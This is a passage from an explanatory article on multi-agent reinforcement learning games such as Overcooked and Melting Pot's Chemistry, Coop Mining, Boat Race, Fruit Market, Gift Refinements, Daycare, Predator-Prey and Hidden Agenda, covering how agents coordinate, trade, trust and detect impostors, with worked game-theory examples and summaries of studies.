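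Self-play has worked well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a game with shared rewards, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a path worth 8 if its partner then makes the best choice. The partner instead chooses badly, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

The self-play agents also had habits that worked only with each other. In *Asymmetric*, they used only one of the two pots and waited for a person to take soup from it while the person was filling the other. In *Ring*, their routine relied on everyone walking in one direction during each part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

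Training an agent with many different partners can prevent such habits, but the partners need to differ in the right ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that added onions to a person's tomato soup, which made the order worthless. The agent had practised with partners that made onion soup in various ways, but none of them preferred tomatoes.

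Practising in many kitchens may help too. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They estimate that over 700 papers have used *Overcooked* to study coordination with strangers, and that almost all of them test agents in the kitchens where they trained. Melting Pot also tests agents on the map where they trained, but with different co-players.

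The researchers first trained a set of partners by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, keeping early, middle and late versions of each so that the partners varied in skill. They then trained a new agent with these partners in many kitchens. This agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next step, which required it to anticipate its partner's movements.

In 100 unfamiliar kitchens, agents that had trained in only one kitchen failed. The new agent did better than an agent that had trained in many kitchens but only with itself. Then 73 people played with six kinds of agent in *Ring* and *Circuit*. The new agent earned the highest average reward, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its five rivals had. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

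In one position in *Ring*, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner is skilled. If the partner is less skilled, it tends to use the onion to complete the soup in the other pot, so that the pair gets at least one soup cooking. But the researchers found that it recognises a partner's general skill better than the partner's specific intentions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes another agent that works out its partner's type and adapts during play. It does well when new partners use strategies similar to those it knows.

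Melting Pot players see only part of the map, whereas *Overcooked* players normally see the whole kitchen. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. In *Circuit*, where the agent saw only 5 by 5 cells, it scored an average of 402 with new partners, compared with 350 and 326 for two earlier methods. When they switched off the information from these estimates in a similar game called *Burrito*, the agent's performance fell most with the partners that were out of sight most often.

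Larger teams have received less attention. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to three and five players, with a trained team joining unfamiliar cooks. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also includes three-player games, in kitchens chosen because cooks who each follow their own routine do badly there. In a kitchen such as *Crowded*, by contrast, one player can make the whole soup, so players may reach a moderate score without any teamwork.

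*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people in 60-second games. Teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the study attributes to differences in people's experience with the game. Such short games give a pair little time to develop shared habits, so they measure first encounters better than lasting partnerships.

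### Chemistry: keeping every cycle running

In *Chemistry*, players carry molecules around the map one at a time, and molecules that come close together may react. A player earns a reward if it is holding a food molecule when the molecule breaks down. Food that no one is holding breaks down more slowly and earns no reward.

In Chemistry, food comes from metabolic cycles, which are loops of reactions that reproduce the molecules they started with. A cycle can repeat as long as it has energy, but energy dissipates. In *Two Metabolic Cycles*, players make more energy by combining a side product of the blue cycle with one from the green cycle. If everyone works on the blue cycle, they get food for a while, but then the energy runs out and both cycles stop. The group therefore needs players on each cycle and someone to combine the side products.

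*Three Metabolic Cycles* adds a yellow cycle, which produces more rewarding food but uses energy faster. A group that runs the yellow cycle too much before learning to run the other two efficiently soon exhausts its initial energy. The group gets the most reward by running all three at once, with the blue and green cycles supplying the energy for the yellow one.

Two other versions contain distractor molecules, which give a small, steady reward to a player holding one. Agents easily learn to hold them, and then rarely explore enough to discover that the cycles give more reward. This habit is called a local optimum because small changes in behaviour reduce the agent's reward, even though a very different behaviour would increase it. For example, an agent that drops its distractor to carry one useful molecule loses reward immediately and may gain nothing until it has learned several more steps.

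The version with two cycles has fewer distractors than players, so some players always have to find another source of reward and may discover the cycles. In the version with three cycles, distractors are plentiful, so the whole group can come to rely on them.

In the test scenarios for *Chemistry*, focal players have to notice which work the bots leave undone. When four focal players join four bots that run only the blue cycle, they should run the green cycle and combine the side products. (Agapiou and colleagues also tell focal players to run the green cycle when the bots run only that one, which is presumably a mistake.) When two focal players join six bots that already cover both cycles, they can help speed up the work or mostly just eat the food the bots make. *Chemistry* therefore has some of the free riding found in *Clean Up*, and its players do not share all their rewards, unlike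 the cooks in *Collaborative Cooking*.

Agents that have learned fixed specialities may fail because the tests draw focal players at random from the trained group. Suppose half the group runs only the blue cycle and the other half only the green one. If the test draws two players independently, they will run the same cycle half the time. Leibo and colleagues built in this penalty because they wanted players to divide the work according to what the others are doing.

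The 2021 suite also had a universalisation test, which filled every place with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. On the early *Metabolic Cycles* game, the OPRE algorithm did well in training and in the other tests but scored low in this one, because some of its agents had become specialists that needed others to do the remaining work. Specialisation can make a group more efficient, but it also makes the group vulnerable to changes in membership.

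### Coop Mining: how much trust gold requires

*CoDreamer* (2024), a study of communicating agents, describes *Coop Mining* as a six-player game. Any player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold gives 8 to each player who mines it, but only if exactly two players strike the same piece within three time steps. The first strike makes the gold flash, which signals to others that they can join in. If no other player strikes it in time, or more than one does, the gold returns to normal and nobody earns anything.

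Let *p* be the chance that exactly one other player helps. Trying for gold then yields an average of 8*p*, and mining iron yields 1. If both take the same time, gold is the better choice when

8*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/8

A player therefore needs only a 12.5% chance of help, compared with 50% in the *Stag Hunt* matrix game. This threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, if an attempt at gold takes as long as mining three pieces of iron.

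An attempt can also fail because too many players join in. Suppose all five other players are near the gold and each joins independently with a probability of 20%. The chance that exactly one joins is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the attempt yields 3.3 on average. If each joins with a probability of 80%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the average yield to 0.05. Players do better moving around in pairs than gathering at the same piece of gold.

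The best choice depends on the bots. A lone focal player with five bots should join any of them if they mine only gold, but should mine iron away from the others if they mine only iron. When five focal players meet one iron-only bot, they can form two pairs, leaving one player out. Agapiou and colleagues write that the five would have to take turns mining gold, but the score would be the same if one player were always left out.

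In another scenario, called "find the cooperator partner", four bots mine only iron and one mines only gold. The focal player can explore the map until it sees a bot trying and failing to mine gold, then stay close to that bot and help. It can keep mining iron while it searches, so it gives up little reward.

Yang and colleagues tested their agent in a two-player version of *Coop Mining* with three of Melting Pot's own bots. It earned an average of 213.5, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for the two earlier methods. This suggests that keeping track of an unseen partner also helps in mining. But the experiment leaves out much of the original problem, because with only two players, nobody can choose between partners and no third player can join and spoil an attempt.

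### Boat Race: finding someone who will row

In *Boat Race*, six players cross a river in pairs to reach apples on the other side. The game is based on an example David Hume used to illustrate his account of property, in which two men row a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other does, and neither would get far alone.

An episode of Boat Race has eight races. Before each one, the players have 75 steps to choose partners. Bars keep them out of the boats during this time, but they can line up. The bars then lift, and the race lasts 225 steps. A player who sits down in a boat can't leave until it reaches the other side, so the first to board has to accept whoever takes the other seat. Anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

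The rowers can paddle or flail. If both paddle together, the boat advances one place every three steps. Flailing gives the boat a 10% chance of advancing on each step, whatever the other rower does. When one rower flails, the other receives a penalty of 0.5 if it has paddled within the last three steps.

Suppose the river is 20 places wide. Two paddlers cross in 60 steps and have 165 steps left to eat apples. If only one player moves the boat, by flailing on every step, the crossing takes 200 steps on average, and the pair has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the deadline. A player whose partner paddles therefore does best to paddle too. If the partner flails, paddling only brings penalties, so it is better to flail. This is another stag hunt, in which flailing is the safe but less rewarding option.

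An observer can tell the two styles apart because a boat with two paddlers moves steadily, while a boat with a flailer moves irregularly and always has an oar in the air. A player can use this difference in the "find the cooperator" scenario, where it joins four bots that flail and one that paddles.

One strategy is for the player to try a new partner in each race until it finds the paddler, then stay with that partner. If it picks partners in random order, it is equally likely to find the paddler in any of the first five races, so it spends an average of six of the eight races with the paddler. The other strategy is to pick anyone for the first race and turn to watch the other boats. If the player can identify the paddler this way, it races with the paddler at least seven times, and 7.2 times on average. These figures assume that the player always gets the seat it wants and crosses in time.

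A bad choice of partner does more harm here than in *Coop Mining*, where a player can leave an unhelpful partner at once. *Boat Race* also requires the player to recognise the paddler in the next race. The two scenarios therefore test both whether an agent cooperates and whether it can learn about possible partners, remember which one was helpful and act on that information.

### Sharing a goal without sharing a plan

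The players in these games mostly want the same thing, whether it is more soup, a steady supply of food, more gold or a quick crossing. But they lack a plan for who will do which job, or confidence that a partner will do its part. They can't discuss these problems, so they have to infer a co-player's role from what it carries and where it goes.

A partner's failure also calls for a different response than in *Clean Up*. Free riders in that game may start cleaning if others punish them, but the threat of punishment wouldn't make an apprentice cook more skilful or help a specialist in the green cycle notice that the blue one needs attention. A player who understands the problem can take over the missing task or, in *Coop Mining* and *Boat Race*, look for a better partner.

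## Trade, prices and gifts: Fruit Market and Gift Refinements

Players in the cooking games share every reward, so they have no reason to bargain. In *Fruit Market* and *Gift Refinements*, each player keeps what it collects in its own inventory, where nobody else can take it, and players gain by trading or giving things away. *Fruit Market* players swap apples for bananas in a single exchange, while in *Gift Refinements* one player has to give first, with no guarantee that the other will give something back.

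### Apples for bananas

*Fruit Market* has two roles. Apple farmers are good at harvesting apples but prefer to eat bananas, and banana farmers are the reverse. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) introduced the game's trading rules in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and studied how agents used them. In their version, an apple farmer on a ripe apple tree gets two apples in one step. On a ripe banana tree, it has only a 5% chance per step of getting two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. Eating an apple gives it a reward of 1, and eating a banana gives it 8. Walking slightly reduces a player's reward, and a player that goes 30 steps without eating loses 1 per step until it eats.

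To trade, a player posts an offer such as "I offer 2 apples for 1 banana", with up to three fruits on each side. Everyone within four cells can see the offer. If one of them posts a matching offer, the game swaps the fruit.

If an apple farmer and a banana farmer each have 150 steps, and every tree takes five steps to reach, each farmer can collect either 50 of the fruit it harvests well or 12 of the fruit it prefers. This simplified example ignores hunger, any penalty for walking, and the time spent eating and trading.

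| | Reward of apple farmer | Reward of banana farmer |
|---|---|---|
| No trade, each harvests its favourite | 96 | 96 |
| 1 apple for 1 banana | 400 | 400 |
| 3 apples for 2 bananas | 258 | 402 |
| 3 apples for 1 banana | 130 | 418 |

Both farmers gain from trading at any of these prices, but the best price is different for each. The banana farmer gains little from the highest price for bananas because its only customer runs out of apples, leaving it to eat 34 bananas that it doesn't much like. With more apple farmers, it could sell those bananas too.

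### Prices and merchants

Johanson and colleagues put ten players on the map at a time, five in each role, drawn from 16 agents that learned separately. They trained a new population from scratch each time they changed the conditions. The agents soon learned to trade. Apple farmers harvested mostly apples and ate almost only bananas.

The agents settled on trading three apples for three bananas when the two kinds of tree were equally common, and three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common. The rules didn't force these prices, since a farmer did better trading at any price on offer than eating the fruit it was good at harvesting.

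The agents responded less to changes in taste. When apples became more rewarding for banana farmers, those farmers should have outbid one another for them, but neither the price of apples nor the harvest rose.

The researchers also tried a stall that traded at a fixed price. When it stood in the middle of the map, the players adopted its price in trades with each other, even when that price was as lopsided as three to one. Its influence faded only after the researchers moved it well beyond the trees.

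Another experiment used a map with three regions. Most trees on the left were apple trees, most on the right were banana trees, and the middle had an equal mix. Whether the regions developed different prices depended on the walls.

| Walls between the regions | Prices that emerged |
|---|---|
| None | 1 apple for 1 banana everywhere |
| Thin: players can trade across but not walk through | Close to 3 apples for 2 bananas at the apple-rich border and 2 apples for 3 bananas at the other |
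| Thick: no trade across | 3 apples for 1 banana in the apple-rich region, 1 for 1 in the middle, 1 apple for 3 bananas in the banana-rich region |

The players earned least in total with thick walls, but some of them benefited. A banana farmer in the apple-rich region earned more when its neighbours couldn't buy bananas from anyone outside.

With thin walls, agents in the middle could profit by buying in one region and selling in the other. None did so while they had plenty of trees. When the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle to a quarter, about half of the agents there became merchants. A merchant could buy three apples for one banana on the apple-rich side, then sell two of them for three bananas on the other side, for a gain of two bananas and an apple. Apple farmers who traded this way earned 22% more than those who mainly sold their own harvest, and banana farmers earned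 32% more.

No merchants appeared on the map without walls, even when scarcity in the middle produced different prices on the two sides. Johanson and colleagues note that the agents there may have had nothing to gain from becoming merchants, because they already earned more than the merchants did on the walled map.

### Why the agents needed help to start trading

A player gets nothing from an offer unless someone nearby happens to make a compatible one, so small changes to the game determined whether trade emerged at all.

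Trade almost vanished when the researchers removed the penalty for hunger, although trained agents hardly ever incurred it. Without the penalty, apple farmers spent much of their time waiting for bananas and ate whatever they harvested almost immediately, so they seldom had anything to sell. The penalty gave them a reason to harvest the fruit that was easy for them to get and carry some spare, which let them discover what offers did. An older learning algorithm, A2C, failed even with the penalty, and half of its agents never did better than they would have by standing still and starving.

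Trade also depended on the rule for matching offers. In the main experiments, two offers were compatible if each player was willing to give at least what the other asked. A banana farmer could offer two bananas for one apple and still trade with someone who asked for only one banana. The game also matched the most generous offers first, which rewarded sellers for trying a better price. When the researchers required offers to match exactly, trade almost disappeared in 4 of 14 settings, and prices often did not reflect which fruit was scarce.

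Agapiou and colleagues describe exact matching in Melting Pot's version of the game, so agents there may adjust their prices more slowly than those in the original experiments.

### Haggling without trust

*Fruit Market* players can bargain through explicit offers, unlike *Territory* players, whose borders are tacit. An apple farmer can ask for three bananas per apple, wait, and ask for fewer if nobody accepts. It can also see its competitors' offers and undercut them, or look elsewhere for a buyer.

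In Fruit Market, neither side has to trust the other, because the game swaps both players' fruit at the same moment. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), an economic study of a trust experiment, points out that many real transactions are neither simultaneous nor cheap to enforce, so one party has to trust the other. For example, a customer who pays a builder in advance for a new roof can lose the money if the builder never does the work.

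Johanson and colleagues tested removing the automatic swap by replacing offers with actions for dropping a fruit on the ground or giving one to the nearest player. Two agents could still trade by giving each other fruit in turn, but the agents almost immediately stopped using these actions. A player that gives away an apple loses it at once, and gains only if someone else has already learned to give a banana in return.

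Melting Pot's four test scenarios for *Fruit Market* leave limited room for haggling. In two of them, eight focal farmers of one type must find a price that eight bots of the other type will accept. In the other two, a lone farmer joins eleven bots that have already settled on a price. Agapiou and colleagues recommend trading at that price, so the newcomer mainly has to recognise the convention.

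### Gifts that triple

In *Gift Refinements*, giving benefits a pair of players as a whole, but not necessarily the giver. Raw tokens appear at random on the map. When a player gives one away with its beam, the recipient gets three refined tokens. If the recipient gives one of those away, it becomes three fully refined tokens, which do not multiply further. One raw token can thus become three and then nine. Tokens of every grade are worth 1 when a player consumes them.

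Agapiou and colleagues give the example of two players who turn one token into nine and split them five and four, using about ten gifts. The pair can also do it in eight:

| Stage | First player holds | Second player holds |
|---|---|---|
| The first player finds a raw token | 1 | 0 |
| It gives the token away | 0 | 3 |
| The second player gives back all three | 9 | 0 |
| The first player returns four | 5 | 4 |

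After the first gift, the second player can cheat by consuming its three tokens, which leaves the first player with nothing. If it gives them back instead, they become nine, and the first player can cheat by consuming them all.

Selfish players who expect never to deal with each other again would not exchange gifts at all. The first player would keep nine tokens rather than five. The second player would expect this and consume its three tokens. The first player would expect that in turn and consume the raw token, so the pair would get a total reward of 1 instead of 9.

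Players can reduce the risk by taking smaller steps. The second player can give back one refined token at a time and wait for a fully refined one in return before giving the next. The players can still reach the five–four split in eight gifts, but once the second player starts giving back, it never holds fewer than two tokens. The first player also has more to lose by cheating early, because the second player still has tokens that will triple.

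New tokens keep appearing during an episode, so a player can also refuse to deal with someone who has cheated it. But the bots in the test scenarios don't do this. Some never give anything, and others keep giving to a focal player that never reciprocates. In two scenarios, the bots also pass on tokens they receive, so a visitor who gives one of them a raw token may get nine back. So although the scenarios can reward an agent for trusting a stranger, they don't penalise it for betraying one.

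### The Trust Game

*Gift Refinements* is inspired by the Trust Game, a laboratory experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) used in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* to study whether people trust strangers. Two anonymous participants each start with $10. The sender can give any part of their $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount given. The receiver then decides how much to send back.

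If the sender gives all $10, the receiver has $40 and the sender has nothing. Any repayment of more than $10 but less than $30 would leave both better off than at the start. But a selfish receiver keeps everything, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

The participants played only once, and the design ruled out contracts and threats of punishment. The procedure was also double-blind, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online economics handbook, so nobody could earn a reputation. Even so, 30 of the 32 senders sent money, and the average was $5.16, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2000.

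*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey of trust experiments by the economist Colin Camerer, who found that the return to trust is around zero. Senders therefore tend to get back about what they sent, and most of the extra money goes to the receivers.

*Gift Refinements* differs from the Trust Game in two ways that make cooperation easier. The players can deal with each other repeatedly, and the first gift sent back triples too, whereas money returned in the Trust Game is not multiplied.

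### Offers in turn

Neither game includes what economists usually mean by bargaining, in which two people argue over how to divide a gain and lose something by delaying. Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple case in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two players divide a dollar. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They continue until they agree, but each round of delay reduces the dollar to a fraction δ of its previous value.

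Let *x* be the share that a proposer can secure. If the other player refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth only δ*x* now. It will therefore accept δ*x* today. The proposer keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ)

If both players lose 10% per round (δ = 0.9), the proposer gets about 53 cents and the other player accepts the remaining 47 cents at once. If the other player is less patient and loses 20% per round, while the proposer still loses 10%, the proposer gets about 71 cents.

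In *Fruit Market*, players don't take turns, and a farmer who waits may lose the deal to a rival. A farmer's bargaining power therefore depends largely on how many others are selling the same fruit. Who makes the offers can still matter. When Johanson and colleagues added an action for accepting someone else's offer, only one type of farmer kept making offers in each of 14 settings. When apple and banana trees were equally common, banana farmers made the offers and earned almost 1,500 per episode, compared with just over 1,000 for apple farmers. Apple farmers could have made offers too, so the difference came from a convention the agents had settled into rather than from the losses that delay causes in Rubinstein's model.

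*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is closer to Rubinstein's set-up. Language-model agents negotiate for a buyer and a seller in a supply chain, and the study varies which side proposes first, how patient each side is, and whether the buyer is a high or low type. It compares the timing, contract and division of the gains with an equilibrium from earlier research.

The seller negotiates without knowing the buyer's type. In some conditions, a rational buyer reveals it truthfully, while in others, both types behave alike, so the seller can't tell which one it faces. The agents receive the numbers that define the problem but not the solution. Their results also depend on the prompts, which differ between buyer and seller, so *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cautions against treating the shares they obtain as evidence of a built-in bargaining bias.

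Players in *Fruit Market* have no comparable private information. Every apple farmer values bananas the same way, and agents can learn this during training. A buyer can't pretend to be less keen than it is, or explain why it deserves a discount. Fruit becomes worthless when the episode ends, but before then no offer expires and no buyer needs its bananas by a certain step.

*Gift Refinements* comes closer to delivery after payment, but the players cannot agree on a price first. If one player gives a token and gets nothing back, it can't tell whether the other broke a deal or thought the token was a gift. The players also can't make promises that the game will enforce.

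Reputation doesn't carry over from one episode to the next, so a player who cheats can start again with partners who don't know about the cheating. People often have more information about how others have behaved. In a second version of the Trust Game, Berg and colleagues told participants how an earlier group had played, and found that this information can strengthen the link between trust and reciprocity.

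## Unequal roles and hidden roles: Daycare, Predator-Prey and Hidden Agenda

In *Daycare*, *Predator-Prey* and *Hidden Agenda*, some players can do things that others can't do at all, or know things that others have to work out. The roles in *Fruit Market* are less unequal, since the two kinds of farmer can do each other's job, but more slowly.

Players can differ in ability, information or aims. The parent in *Daycare* can pick fruit from trees, which the child can't do. The impostor in *Hidden Agenda* knows everyone's role, while the other players know only their own. In *Predator-Prey*, the two sides have opposed aims because predators earn rewards by eating the prey. These differences often occur together, but the two roles in *Bach or Stravinsky* differ only in their aims.

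The distinction matters because a player who lacks an ability needs help, while one who lacks information needs a signal or a chance to observe. Other players won't provide these if they gain by withholding them.

### Daycare: a parent that doesn't know what to fetch

In *Daycare*, one parent and one child look for red and yellow fruit, which grows on both trees and shrubs.

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
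| Can pick fruit from | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only |
| Can eat | Both kinds of fruit | One kind |
| Can tell the two kinds of fruit apart | No | Yes |
| Can tell trees from shrubs | Yes | No |

The child therefore knows which fruit it wants but can't tell which fruit it can reach, while the parent can reach all the fruit but doesn't know which to fetch. According to meltingpot-pz's *Daycare*, which documents an unofficial version of the game, the child has a 30% chance of success each time it tries to pick fruit from a shrub. Five tries in a row fail on 17% of shrubs and on every tree, so repeated failure suggests that the plant is a tree. If the child keeps trying anyway, the parent can treat this as pointing at the fruit the child wants.

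A child that goes 200 steps without eating has a tantrum, which takes it out of the game for 100 steps. During that time, the parent earns nothing from the fruit it eats. Both players can always see how long ago the child last ate.

The tantrum rule gives even a selfish parent a reason to help. Suppose the child finds no food by itself. A parent that ignores it can earn rewards for only 200 of every 300 steps. Feeding the child just before each tantrum would prevent this loss, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than a third of the parent's time, or about 67 of every 200 steps. But the parent gains nothing by feeding the child more often than that, even though each extra fruit would reward the child.

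### How Daycare differs from an assistance game

*Daycare* resembles an assistance game, in which a helper has to find out what someone wants while trying to provide it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a preference θ that only the human knows. Both can see the state of the world and each other's actions. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences without adopting them as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should make her coffee.

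Because the two share every reward, the human may gain by teaching the robot, even at some immediate cost. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples:

| What the human makes | Value | What the robot then makes | Value | Total |
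|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gains 4.1 later by giving up 0.02 at first. If she makes two staples, the total is 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 whenever θ is above 41/92. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when she valued the two items equally.

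Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot later performed better when the simulated person had taken a route that showed what was valuable across the map than when she had taken the most rewarding route.

Agapiou and colleagues point out that *Daycare* isn't strictly an assistance game, because the parent also likes to eat, so its rewards are strongly linked to the child's but not identical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast assistance games with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employee, for example, wants different things from the employer. *Daycare* combines the two, since the parent lacks information about what the child wants and also has wishes of its own.

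*Daycare* also divides information differently from an assistance game, where the only hidden information is the human's preference, which the robot doesn't know. In *Daycare*, the child cannot tell which plants are within its reach. The parent can't distinguish the two kinds of fruit, so knowing that the child likes yellow fruit wouldn't help it choose which fruit to pick. It has to learn from the child's behaviour which plants to use.

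A child and a parent that have never met also have no agreed signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how much a prior agreement can help in theory. It gives methods for a human and an assistant to learn over *T* rounds of play, and an upper limit on how far their total reward can fall short of about 63% of the best possible. Without an agreement, the limit grows in proportion to *T*^(3/4). If the two agree beforehand which sequences of human actions stand for which assistant policies, it grows roughly in proportion to √*T*. For 10,000 rounds, these expressions equal 1,000 and 100, although the actual limits also depend on other factors.

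Tests of assistance games have often been as simple as *Daycare*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that a few earlier studies used small grids and unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

### Hungry children and well-fed parents

*marl-jax* (2023), which introduced a software framework for training groups of agents, reports scores for two learning algorithms in the four *Daycare* scenarios.

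| Focal player | Bot | IMPALA's score | OPRE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | A parent that fetches whatever fruit the child tries to pick | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Child | A parent that ignores the child | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Parent | A child that keeps trying to pick the fruit it wants | 109.11 | 126.00 |
| Parent | A child that soon gives up and looks elsewhere | 154.56 | 171.33 |

The trained children earned almost nothing, whether the parent followed them to help or ignored them. With the parent that ignored them, they could have eaten from the shrubs, so they had apparently not learned to feed themselves. Their scores with the helpful parent are therefore weak evidence about whether they could have learned to signal.

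The parents' high scores don't show that they helped the child either, since the scores don't include the child's rewards. A parent may have earned more with the independent child simply because that child had fewer tantrums.

*CoDreamer* reports that agents able to exchange messages did better than similar agents without messages in a set of four games including *Daycare*. The result combines all four games, so it doesn't show how much the messages helped the parents and children in *Daycare*.

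### Predator-Prey: safety in numbers

The prey in *Predator-Prey* earn a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 18 for an acorn. They can eat an apple at once, but an acorn takes a long time, and they can't move while eating it. Predators earn rewards by eating prey. They run faster than prey but tire sooner, and both recover by standing still. A coloured bar above each player shows everyone how tired that player is. A player eaten by a predator returns after 200 steps.

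Prey can protect one another by staying close together. A predator's attempt to catch one fails if there are more prey than predators within a radius of 3, not counting prey that are eating acorns. meltingpot-pz's *Predator Prey*, another page of the unofficial documentation, adds that exhausted players don't count either, and that the predator succeeds if the numbers are equal.

Under this rule, a herd of eight prey is safe from five predators as long as the herd stays within the radius and none of the prey are exhausted. Two of the eight can eat acorns without endangering the herd, because the other six still outnumber the predators. If a third starts eating, it alone gets the reward from its acorn, but only five prey now count and the predators can catch any of the eight.

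Prey are also tempted to leave the herd, because the first player to reach a piece of food eats it. Suppose a prey player in a herd eats an apple every 20 steps on average, so it would miss 10 apples if it were caught and spent 200 steps out of play. If it leaves for an acorn worth 18 apples, it breaks even at a 64% chance of being caught before it gets anything from the acorn. (This ignores the time the acorn takes to eat.) A selfish player may therefore take a large risk, and its leaving also weakens the herd's protection.

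On some maps, prey can also stay safe by going into tall grass, which predators cannot enter, although a predator can still catch prey at the edge. The four maps differ in how useful the grass is.

| Map | Predators | Prey | Food and shelter | What the prey can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open* | 3 | 10 | A large field of apples and acorns, with safe grass | Graze as a herd, or carry acorns to the grass |
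| *Alley Hunt* | 5 | 8 | Apples in a maze with many dead ends | Work together to get past the predators near the safe grass |
| *Orchard* | 5 | 8 | Apples to the north of the safe grass and acorns to the east | Carry acorns to the grass, which is close by |
| *Random Forest* | 5 | 8 | Acorns only, and patches of grass too small to be safe | Use the grass to slow predators down, and stay near other prey |

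On *Open* and *Orchard*, prey can therefore do well without relying much on one another, so a high score there doesn't show that agents have learned to form a herd. *Random Forest* is a better test of herding because it has no fully safe place to eat. However, when one focal prey joins seven unfamiliar prey on that map, even an agent trained directly on the scenario does no better than a random one. The same is true in the *Clean Up* scenario with free riders.

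Predators face a similar conflict between their own interests and the group's. They can eat one another, which earns no reward but removes a competitor. In *Alley Hunt*, the prey start near a narrow passage, and each time one predator eats another, the prey can escape through it more easily.

Predators also have to decide whether to gather or spread out. Two predators can't catch any of three prey that stay together, but three can. In *Orchard*, though, at least one predator should guard the acorns while most guard the way to the apples. If the prey specialise in acorns, most predators should guard the acorns instead. Agapiou and colleagues recommend that a lone focal predator watch where the other predators go and cover whichever side needs it.

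### Hidden Agenda: finding the impostor

*Hidden Agenda* resembles party games such as *Mafia* and the video game *Among Us*, in which players try to find out who is secretly working against them. Four crewmates collect gems and drop them into a grate in the centre of the map. One impostor tries to stop them with a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the episode. The game can end in three ways, apart from a draw after 3,000 steps:

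- **The crewmates finish the task.** They need 32 gems and can carry two at a time, so they have to make at least 16 deliveries.
- **The crewmates vote out the impostor.**
- **The impostor leaves only one crewmate in play.** The others may be frozen or voted out.

A vote begins when a crewmate sees the impostor fire at someone else, or after 200 steps without a vote. The game moves the active players to a separate room for 25 steps, where all of them, including the impostor, can vote for a player or abstain. They can see how everyone else is voting and change their own votes, but only the final votes count. They have no language, so voting is their only explicit way to share suspicions.

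*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduced the game with a rule that removed a player if at least half of the active players voted against it, whereas Melting Pot requires a simple majority. With four active players, the original rule required two votes rather than three, so the impostor needed to mislead only one crewmate to remove another.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained groups of five agents, in which one always played the impostor and four always played crewmates. In all ten runs with the standard A3C algorithm, the impostor came to win mainly by freezing the crewmates.

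The researchers then gave the agents extra help during training. The part of each agent that estimates future reward could see everyone's role and distance, and the agent also practised predicting who the impostor was. The agent did not have access to this hidden information when choosing its actions. In five of ten runs with these agents, the impostor came to dominate by freezing crewmates. Crewmates won mainly by voting in three runs and by finishing the task in two.

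Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, meaning only that learning settled there. The agents' strategies weren't necessarily best responses to one another. Once one side started winning quickly, the other had too little chance to learn an effective reply. The researchers had also chosen the game's settings to produce varied strategies, so the five–three–two split doesn't show how hard it generally is to find an impostor.

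In the runs where crewmates won, they had learned to identify the impostor earlier in training. By the end, their prediction errors were similar in all runs. Learning to identify the impostor early may therefore have mattered more than how well the crewmates could do it by the end.

In the runs where crewmates won by finishing the task, they tended to work in pairs, and partners tended to cast the same final vote. Kopparapu and colleagues compare the pairing to the "buddy system" in *Among Us*, in which one partner can report an attack on the other. But partners who stay close see many of the same events, so they might vote alike without influencing each other.

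In one episode, the impostor fired at the pink crewmate and missed. The others seemed unsure which of the two had fired, and they wrongly voted out the pink crewmate. The impostor later fired at the green crewmate and missed, and in the next round the green crewmate voted against it almost continuously. The purple crewmate eventually switched its vote to the impostor, and the crew won. This account is Kopparapu and colleagues' interpretation of the votes, and it doesn't establish why the purple crewmate switched.

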